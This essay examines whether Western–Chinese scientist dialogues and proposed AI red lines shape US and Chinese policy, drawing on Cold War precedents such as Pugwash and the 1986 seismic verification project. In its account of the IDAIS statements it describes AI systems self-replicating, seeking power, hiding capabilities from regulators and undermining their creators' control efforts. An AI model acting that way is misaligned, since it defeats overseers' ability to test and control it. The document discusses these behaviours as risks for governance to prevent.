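# Whether scientist dialogues and red lines influence US and Chinese AI policy

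## How a scientists' statement could reach state policy

Since 2023, leading AI scientists from China and Western countries have met repeatedly and signed joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The scientists propose red lines, which are limits that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross, whatever the benefit. Over the same period, the American and Chinese governments have begun to address AI in their own diplomacy. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi opened an official dialogue on AI. The scientists may have influenced some of this diplomacy, but governments have plenty of other reasons to worry about AI, and a policy that comes six months after a statement may be unrelated to it.

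### Why two rivals might accept the same limit

The argument for cooperation starts from dangers that cross borders. If a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, the epidemic threatens both Shanghai and Chicago, whichever country's company trained the model. Each state therefore has a selfish reason to want limits on both countries' models. R. David Edelman, a former US official who spent seven years in an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust, citing biological weapons and hacking by non-state groups as examples.

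Fear of losing ground keeps each state from acting alone. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, published by Founders Pledge, which advises donors and funds several such dialogues, connects this fear to the "security dilemma". In this dilemma, one state arms because it feels insecure, its rival takes this for hostility and arms too, and both end up less safe although neither meant harm. A limit that both accept would reduce this fear, provided each can tell whether the other is complying.

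Scientists have a role because governments are slow to work out such limits themselves. Edelman said officials lack the time for long technical studies, and unofficial talks let experts try out ideas that governments can later disown.

Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, expects the most important actions for now to be domestic, with few bargains of the kind "We do X because you've promised to do it too." If he is right, a joint statement could still influence policy by persuading each government separately that the danger is real.

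Dialogues also carry risks. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that some safety techniques make AI systems more useful, so sharing them strengthens a rival, and that participants may reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. They think many topics, including agreement on red lines, avoid both problems.

### Who is in the room

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. Xu and Sun noted in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI had been foreign-policy and military people, and few had been scientists or engineers.

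Track 2 dialogues are less separate from government than the label suggests. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides usually expect participants to brief their own governments afterwards, even when no official attended. Officials also use Track 2 for "trial balloons", asking a participant to float an idea and watching how the other side reacts before deciding whether to raise it officially. This makes it harder to assign credit, because an idea that seems to have passed from experts to a government may have started in the government.

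### What a red line forbids

People who argue about red lines often mean different things by the term. A line can limit what a system is able to do (its capabilities), what it does (its behaviour), or how people use it. In the case of biological weapons, a capability line would forbid a company to release, or perhaps even train, a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A behaviour line would allow the model to have that knowledge but require it to refuse to share it, even when a user tries to trick it. Under a use line, the law would punish the person who asks the model for help.

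Governments enforce limits on AI use, behaviour and capability differently. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and colleagues observed that governments typically enforce limits on use by penalising offenders afterwards, but can also enforce limits on behaviour through design requirements that apply beforehand. A limit on capability requires the developer to show before release that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

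*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that national prohibitions in those jurisdictions mostly restrict how AI is used, whereas the international debate on red lines is mostly about what AI can do. A government can therefore draw a red line without adopting anything the scientists proposed. For instance, a ban on social scoring does not stop developers from building models that can help make weapons.

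The looser term "threshold" adds to the confusion. The OECD acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, but uses "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability paired with particular safeguards. Crossing such a threshold calls for precautions, but not necessarily a halt.

Precision also matters, because a precise red line is probably easier to enforce, though probably harder to get signed, than a vague one. An essay on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, contrasts two proposed lines. A ban on self-replication is fairly easy to test, because copying involves identifiable actions. A ban on "power-seeking" is much harder to test, because it is unclear whether, for example, a persuasive answer counts. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over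 red lines for AI that does AI research. One complained that the more concrete a line becomes, the further it drifts from the danger that prompted it.

### Five ways in

The most direct route is for scientists to brief officials. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior Western and Chinese scientists, met in Beijing. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists agreed on a set of red lines and presented them the next day to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". Officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, so this is evidence of little more than that the proposal reached people in government.

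Experts can also draft wording for officials to use. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that around 2020, American and Chinese participants in Track 2 talks were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge calls such work a "diplomatic subsidy", by analogy with a theory that lobbyists mainly do research and drafting for legislators who already agree with them. The analogy implies that drafting helps willing officials do more but doesn't persuade unwilling ones.

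Influence on a policy's wording can be traced. Sheehan (2023) did this in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, following terms in finished Chinese rules back to the people who had introduced them. The phrase "deep synthesis", in China's 2022 rules on synthetic media, came from the technology company Tencent, which had promoted it in place of the politically awkward "deepfakes". Tencent is a company, not a scientist, but its example shows that outsiders can get their language into binding Chinese rules.

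Dialogues can also influence policy more slowly, by training advisers. Few people know both AI governance and US–Chinese relations, so a government that needs staff or advice may turn to those who have spent years in these dialogues. Participants can also keep a subject under discussion during an administration that has no interest in it.

Scientists can also press for new institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks.

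Finally, a scientists' statement could reach state policy through the public. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

It is hard to say how well any of this works. Founders Pledge considers raising officials' awareness of a danger, in private or through joint statements, the strongest mechanism, but its list describes ways dialogues could work and is not meant as proof that they do. It cites one of the few attempts to measure this, Tobias Böhmelt's study of conflict mediation, which found that official mediation combined with unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. This is weak evidence, as Founders Pledge says, because unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts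 that were easier to settle.

### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

In Washington, authority over AI is scattered and shifts quickly. White House staff set the direction and draft executive orders. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main technical contact for AI developers. Only Congress can pass a national statute, and it has struggled to do so. Roll Call (2026) reported in January that attempts to override state AI laws had failed amid opposition from both parties.

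The officials who shape US AI policy also change. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two architects of AI policy, had stepped back or were about to leave, while the Commerce and Treasury secretaries were gaining influence. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-way fight among Commerce, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions. Scientists can approach many officials in this system, but any one of them may lose the argument to another department or leave within months.

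Beijing has a steeper hierarchy. According to Sheehan, Communist Party leaders and commissions give political direction and approval, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues the major development plans, and ministries and agencies write nearly all the regulations. Two agencies stand slightly above the rest. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has been the lead author of binding AI rules, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries. Sheehan sees a recurring problem for foreigners in that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while powerful people often don't have the experience or the wish to talk.

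Academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China, Singer and colleagues write, and some advise senior leaders directly. Professor Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the leadership at a Politburo study session on AI and offered policy recommendations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who took part in the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, is an outside adviser to the State Council. A foreign scientist's best chance of reaching China's leaders is therefore probably through a Chinese colleague, whereas an American scientist in Washington can approach officials, legislators and the press all at once.

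Centralisation may even help a scientists' statement reach state policy. Founders Pledge draws on Matthew Evangelista's research on the Soviet Union, where an idea could prevail against powerful institutions if the general secretary accepted it. Founders Pledge concedes that whether this holds for today's China is a major uncertainty.

### Telling influence from coincidence

An idea can get a long way into a government or hardly any distance, and it helps to have names for the stages.

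| Stage | What changes | What would count as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Officials begin to discuss the danger | Speeches, briefings, meeting agendas |
| Official wording | The idea appears in a government's own text | A phrase in a plan, or in a readout (a government's published summary of a meeting) |
| Institutions | Somebody has the job of dealing with it | An office with staff, a budget and a mandate |
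| Binding rules | The law obliges someone to act or refrain | A regulation with penalties, a licence condition |
| Conduct | Companies, agencies or armed forces act differently | A model held back, a test carried out, a system switched off |

Ideas need not pass through these stages in order. A company may change its conduct before any rule requires it, and a government may repeat a phrase for years without acting on it.

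None of this shows who was responsible. Scholars of environmental treaties had the same difficulty when they studied campaign groups. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) proposed that influence occurs when such groups intentionally pass on information that alters what negotiators do. Andresen and Gulbrandsen complained that studies had often confused influence with activity, resources or access, such as a meeting with a minister. According to Greenspan's summary, Betsill and Corell's method for finding evidence of influence is to trace the sequence of events and ask what would have happened without the group.

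Applied to AI, that method requires scientists to have proposed the idea before officials took it up, not merely before the final policy appeared. It also requires a documented route from the scientists to the officials, such as a briefing, a shared draft or a borrowed phrase. A gap in the record is weaker evidence against influence in Beijing, where outsiders see little of the internal debate, than in Washington, where officials leak and testify.

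The next test, and the hardest, is whether the change would have happened anyway. Other possible causes are easy to find. When the Trump administration turned towards AI oversight in the spring of 2026, Fortune (2026) attributed the shift mainly to the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. A model like that could alarm officials who had never read a scientists' statement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement, so the answer is usually a matter of degree.

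In an invented case, twenty scientists sign a statement in March proposing that no AI system should order synthetic DNA without human approval. In April one of them briefs a deputy health minister, and in September the ministry bans such orders. A newspaper credits the scientists because their statement preceded the ban and the briefing is on record.

The ministry then opens its files, which show that the scientists had access but did not influence the September rule. The previous December, a hospital's purchasing software had ordered a dangerous sequence by mistake, and in January the ministry had sent suppliers a draft ban. The September rule matches that draft line by line. A neighbouring country, whose officials had met none of the scientists, adopted the same ban that autumn after hearing about the hospital.

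The conclusion would change slightly if the January draft had required "human approval" and the September rule had required "approval by a named person", a phrase found elsewhere only in the scientists' statement. The scientists would then have improved the wording of a ban that was coming anyway.

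## The Cold War precedent for scientists' contacts

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists who met in Beijing wrote that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. Nobody can show that a nuclear war would otherwise have happened, but historians can check whether scientists deserve the credit they often get for two treaties, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They can also examine a smaller project from 1986, which is unusually well documented.

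### How the Pugwash meetings began

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with much more force than its designers expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One crewman died. The accident alarmed people around the world, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. This was the first of the Pugwash Conferences, which continue today.

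Participants attended the Pugwash conferences as individuals, but the Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them and hoped to use them for propaganda. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that some Western critics therefore saw Pugwash scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. They add that Pugwash's influence is hard to assess because the conferences worked informally and many relevant records remain classified.

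### The 1963 test ban

Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) gives the usual account. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record tremors without a crew, and the idea influenced the treaty signed the next year.

The idea addressed the main obstacle, which was that Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow suspected they would be spies. It also reached both leaders quickly. Shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy agreed in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the conference had produced "some interesting suggestions", though he wanted more stations than Nikita Khrushchev had offered, and inspections too.

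By December Kennedy was playing down the proposal. Khrushchev had described it as a British idea that the United States had accepted. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet idea, that the American scientists who signed the proposal spoke only for themselves, and that none of them were seismologists.

The bigger problem for the usual account is that the treaty leaves out underground nuclear tests, which the black boxes were meant to detect. It bans tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The two sides never agreed on inspections, so they dropped the part of the ban that needed them. The United States had been suggesting a ban limited in this way since 1959, according to the National Security Archive (2003), which published declassified records of the talks. The Soviet weapons physicist Viktor Adamskii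 later described how he and his colleagues, worried about fallout, had pressed their government for a ban that exempted underground tests.

Scientists have a stronger claim to have influenced policy through official channels. In the summer of 1958 the governments sent experts to Geneva to study how to monitor a nuclear test ban. The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three stopped, and the pause lasted until 1961. But the governments had asked for this advice, and the Soviet Union had already announced its own halt in March, which put pressure on Washington to respond.

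The leaders also had their own reasons to want a treaty. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. Khrushchev worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Voters feared fallout, and the missile crisis had frightened both the leaders and the public. Pugwash gave the negotiators something to discuss when they were stuck, but there is little evidence that it produced the treaty.

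### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The case for Pugwash is better on missile defence. In the 1960s both superpowers were working on missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists came to think these defences were dangerous. If one side builds them, the other can overwhelm them by building more warheads, which is usually cheaper. Defences also make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis, since the attacker's defences then only have to stop the warheads the victim has left.

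Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* attributes the treaty largely to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and what to do about it. In his account, American arms-control specialists helped plan US negotiating positions, proposed ways to verify compliance, suggested conditions for withdrawal and passed their ideas on to the Soviet Union. Many of them worked inside or alongside the US government, so they were much closer to power than the word "scientists" implies.

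In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace the ideas to Moscow, and concluded that such transnational networks sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy. In a 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani examined Evangelista's evidence on missile defence step by step. The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Before Pugwash, scientists from the two countries had almost nowhere to have such conversations.

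The next link, from the scientists to the Soviet leadership, is weaker. The scientists had the connections, and Soviet officials attended a related meeting in December 1967, but there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told the leaders. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have decided that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they had little to lose by giving it up and would have signed the treaty anyway. Or they may still have had hopes for it, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably crucial. Rani nevertheless counts the treaty as a big win for unofficial diplomacy, which seems generous when the odds that the warnings mattered are close to even. Pugwash's contribution was also to spread an argument that Americans had already worked out elsewhere.

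Satellites are another possible explanation for the ABM Treaty. By the early 1970s each side could photograph the other's launchers and large radars from orbit, and the treaty relied on this instead of inspectors. That avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a full test ban, and goodwill among physicists could not have replaced it. But satellites only explain how the two governments could check a treaty, not why they wanted one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that different supporters of the ABM Treaty saw it as a way to achieve disarmament, stability or advantage over the rival. If so, the scientists didn't need to persuade every supporter to share their reasons for wanting the treaty.

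### Seismometers near the test sites

By the 1980s the argument over underground testing had hardly changed. American opponents of a full ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, or pass it off as an earthquake. They also argued that such a secretive state would never let foreigners check.

On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan declined. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, met the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel in Copenhagen. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Velikhov knew that Reagan's officials were hinting at Soviet cheating and suggested inviting a credible third party to verify that the tests had stopped.

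Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been working on a similar plan. He presented it at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Within days, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

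The instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use. Von Hippel and colleagues illustrate why with two recordings that a Norwegian station made in 1979. A distant earthquake hides a half-kiloton Soviet nuclear test at low frequencies, but the test appears as a sharp spike at higher frequencies, where the earthquake's signal is weaker. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC expected the permanent stations, with sensors in boreholes about 300 feet deep, to detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site, and put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

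The project was only partly private. Velikhov had said in Copenhagen that "we do not need anyone's permission", but in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* he said he had already talked to Gorbachev and to Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, and had permission. In *On building seismic stations* (1986), issued on the day the Americans arrived, the CPSU Central Committee put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the party's propaganda department to publicise the project. Moscow clearly saw a use for the scientists, but letting foreigners put instruments next to its main nuclear test site was a large concession to make for publicity.

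The US government was less welcoming. Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle publicly criticised the project, though other officials quietly helped. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a demonstration of its preferred way of measuring explosions, and they did not get to Nevada until 1988.

The project weakened the political objection most. On 8 August 1986, a month after the equipment arrived, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union limited its tests too. The NRDC, which had briefed members, reported that key moderates had seen the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Evidence of influence is rarely clearer than this in such cases, though the NRDC was describing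 its own success.

The vote didn't change the law because negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure that autumn. American testing continued until 1992, when Congress passed a moratorium and ordered the government to negotiate a full ban. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The resulting treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to von Hippel and colleagues.

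The technical objection also weakened, but it never fully disappeared. Very small explosions in caverns remained hard to tell from mining blasts, and how much risk of cheating to accept is a political choice. In *The politics of verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue that opponents of a ban presented ordinary measurement uncertainty as a fatal flaw. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on the House measure as a congressional staffer, but the tactic they describe is familiar.

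Gorbachev's moratorium came before the project, so the seismologists can't have caused it. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few crude accounts of the economic pressure on Moscow. Soviet leaders who could no longer afford the arms race had good reason to listen to physicists who wanted to end it. The public mattered as well. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, and von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

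### Contacts with Chinese scientists

China was at the first Pugwash meeting, but its scientists stopped attending in the 1960s, as Beijing fell out with Moscow, and returned only in the mid-1980s. In 1988 the arms-control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which already met regularly with Soviet scientists, began similar talks with a Chinese group. In the mid-1990s US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories started their own exchange, on subjects such as guarding nuclear material. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, during the best years of these contacts, though it was also under heavy diplomatic pressure to do so.

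In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchange collapsed. Beijing suspended official arms-control talks the same year, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The academies kept meeting, and in 2008 they published a joint glossary of about a thousand nuclear terms in English and Chinese, a useful but modest result for twenty years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) called the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with China and Russia dim, and in July 2024 Beijing broke off official arms-control talks again, this time over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

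### What carries over to AI

Some of the conditions that helped scientists' contacts succeed in the Cold War also hold for AI. The danger crosses borders, as fallout did, and some Chinese scientists advise their leaders. It is less clear that any of them is as close to Xi Jinping as Velikhov was to Gorbachev. Such access mattered less once the Soviet system loosened after 1989. Evangelista (1995) found in *The paradox of state strength* that disarmament advocates could then promote their policies more freely but were less effective at getting them implemented.

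Pugwash also filled a gap in contact between scientists that is much smaller today. Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers, and many have studied or worked together, so a Chinese scientist can learn why Western colleagues are worried without attending a special dialogue.

Other Cold War conditions are missing today. Only governments tested nuclear weapons, so a government that wanted to stop could do so. Private companies develop most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), so each government would have to bind its own companies before it could promise anything to the other.

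AI models are also harder to count than missiles. In 1989 Velikhov arranged for American and Soviet scientists to test radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser, and a helicopter picked up neutrons from a nuclear warhead 70 metres away. A copied AI model emits no such signal. Chips and data centres are physical and easier to find, but inspectors who counted them would still not know what a model could do. Chris McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* and says that any agreement limiting Chinese AI would be impossible to verify. Opponents of the test ban made a similar argument and overstated their case, but seismologists had decades of practice at detecting explosions, and nobody has a comparable record with AI.

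### The missing crisis

McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, also argues that China's leaders have never been through a crisis like the one that made Moscow bargain. He writes that American–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis, but nine months after it the two countries had a hotline and a test ban. The crisis had given their leaders a visceral sense of responsibility. In his view, China's lack of a similar experience partly explains its scepticism of arms control.

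McGuire's argument has some support. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that, with the crisis over, a test ban had become a far simpler question. But the talks had achieved more before the crisis than McGuire suggests. The two countries had observed a testing moratorium for almost three years, and in 1959 they had signed a treaty that bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica. In his message shortly before the crisis, Kennedy described a ban on all but underground tests as "within striking distance". He was too optimistic, since Khrushchev rejected such a ban until late spring 1963. But Khrushchev's continued refusal also means the crisis alone hadn't persuaded him. I would change my reading if Soviet records showed otherwise.

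China had a nuclear scare in 1969, when its border clashes with the Soviet Union became so serious that its leaders left Beijing for fear of a nuclear attack. They responded by holding border talks and sought better relations with the United States, but they also kept building their arsenal, so a scare does not reliably produce arms control. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents without having experienced an AI catastrophe together.

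Rather than wait for a disaster, McGuire would tighten export controls until China is so far behind that it prefers to negotiate. The test-ban talks are evidence against that plan. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had refused to admit inspectors because "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

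## The scientists' statements of 2023 to 2026

Like Pugwash, which grew out of a manifesto, the AI dialogues followed a public warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Two of the Chinese signatories, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attended the first IDAIS meeting that October. The statement named no particular policy, so a government could agree with it and do nothing. The five IDAIS statements since then are longer and contain requests, some specific enough to check.

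### Oxford, October 2023

Zhang convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research non-profit FAR AI organised the event with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded. The participants met at the Ditchley Foundation's country house near Oxford. The group wanted to "inform intergovernmental processes" and published its statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened.

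CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them at Chinese institutions. Their central claim was that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", meaning a risk of extinction or something nearly as final. The Chinese version is slightly stronger, using "will" instead of "may".

The signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, track AI accidents and require developers to undergo independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines, though they did not say what these should be, and to be able to shut down any system that crossed one, including all its copies. That is feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but for a model that anyone can download, it would mean finding copies on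 private machines worldwide. This may be why the signatories wanted registration to also cover open-source copies.

Their most measurable request was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. A specific number makes influence easier to trace. Officials could have picked up a phrase like "human control" anywhere, but if a ministry demanded that a third of research budgets go to safety, it would be fairly clear where the idea came from.

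### Beijing, March 2024

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR AI, held the second meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the founders. The Chinese signatories included the State Council adviser Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Chinese and Western signatories warned of catastrophe "within our lifetimes" and proposed five red lines, which the Oxford group had not done.

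| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the signatories left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | How much human involvement counts as assistance |
| Power seeking | Take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | When an increase is undue |
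| Assisting weapon development | "Substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial, and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

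A developer would violate the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception by building a system with the forbidden ability, even if the system never used it. The line on power seeking covers only what a system does. Enforcing the other lines depends on the line on deception, because regulators would have to rely on tests to find out whether a model could copy itself or hack into a bank, and a model that could reliably hide its abilities would make those tests worthless.

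The IDAIS participants also outlined how to enforce the red lines. Each government would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, so that it knew what its companies were building and could stop dangerous systems from spreading. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their rules fell short of a common standard. The signatories also repeated the request for a third of research budgets, this time addressing both developers and government funders.

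The market penalty would work best against countries that need foreign customers. The United States and China have huge home markets and make most of the products that others would refuse to buy, so it is hard to see who would impose the penalty on them. Both would also have to let outsiders grade their laws.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account of the scientists' meeting with Chinese officials, names one of the executives who attended, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, but describes the officials only as "senior". This makes it hard to trace the meeting's influence on policy any further, since an adviser at the science ministry and a member of the Politburo would have very different chances of acting on what they heard.

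The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* called the officials' presence a signal of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". It is reasonable to infer endorsement of the forum, because senior officials are unlikely to discuss human extinction with foreigners in Beijing without approval. But the organisers reported enthusiasm and no commitments, so extending that endorsement to the outcomes goes too far.

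### Venice, September 2024

The Safe AI Forum held the third meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, at the institute's house in Venice. Besides the founders, the signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman and an executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. They described AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits every country whoever pays for it, and asked states to keep cooperation on it separate from their competition over AI capabilities. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels (2024), who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, called this the "first-ever consensus" among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI in those terms. The Oxford signatories had used the phrase "global public good" a year earlier.

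The Venice group added institutions that might make the red lines work. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) proposed that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents, and that these authorities meet in an international body to agree on rules for registering models and reporting incidents, "tripwires" that trigger a response, and contingency plans. Suppose a test in California showed that a new model could copy itself onto outside servers. The developer would report this to the American authority, which would alert its Chinese counterpart, and the two would already have a plan for finding and shutting down any copies. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 resembles a small part of this scheme, but it also resembles the 1963 hotline, so diplomats could easily have thought of it without AI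 scientists.

The second proposal would require developers to provide more evidence of safety for more capable models. Governments would set early-warning thresholds short of the red lines. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a more capable one would have to submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system is safe, like those engineers prepare in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check the safety case, and a government could require experts to approve it before training continued. Monitoring would continue after release. The signatories thought testing alone was insufficient because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A model that passes may still have a dangerous ability that the testers failed to bring out.

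The group also called for research into verification, meaning ways for a state to check what developers, and eventually other states, say about their AI. The methods range from ordinary audits to mechanisms built into AI chips. Of the proposals in the IDAIS texts, this comes closest to the seismometers of 1986, although the seismologists already had working instruments.

Futurism found the Venice statement strong on what to do about the risks but "relatively vague" on what they were and how they might arise. That is fair to the Venice text on its own, which mostly refers to the Beijing list for the dangers. Zhang was more positive, saying in the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang gives no example and, as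 one of the founders, is not impartial.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before China's annual World AI Conference there. The Safe AI Forum's partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, as well as a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advised Elon Musk's company xAI.

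Earlier statements had mostly described the danger as a future one. In Shanghai the scientists wrote that some current systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) saw heightened urgency in that sentence, but noted that much of the rest of the text repeated points from earlier meetings. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive signed the statement.

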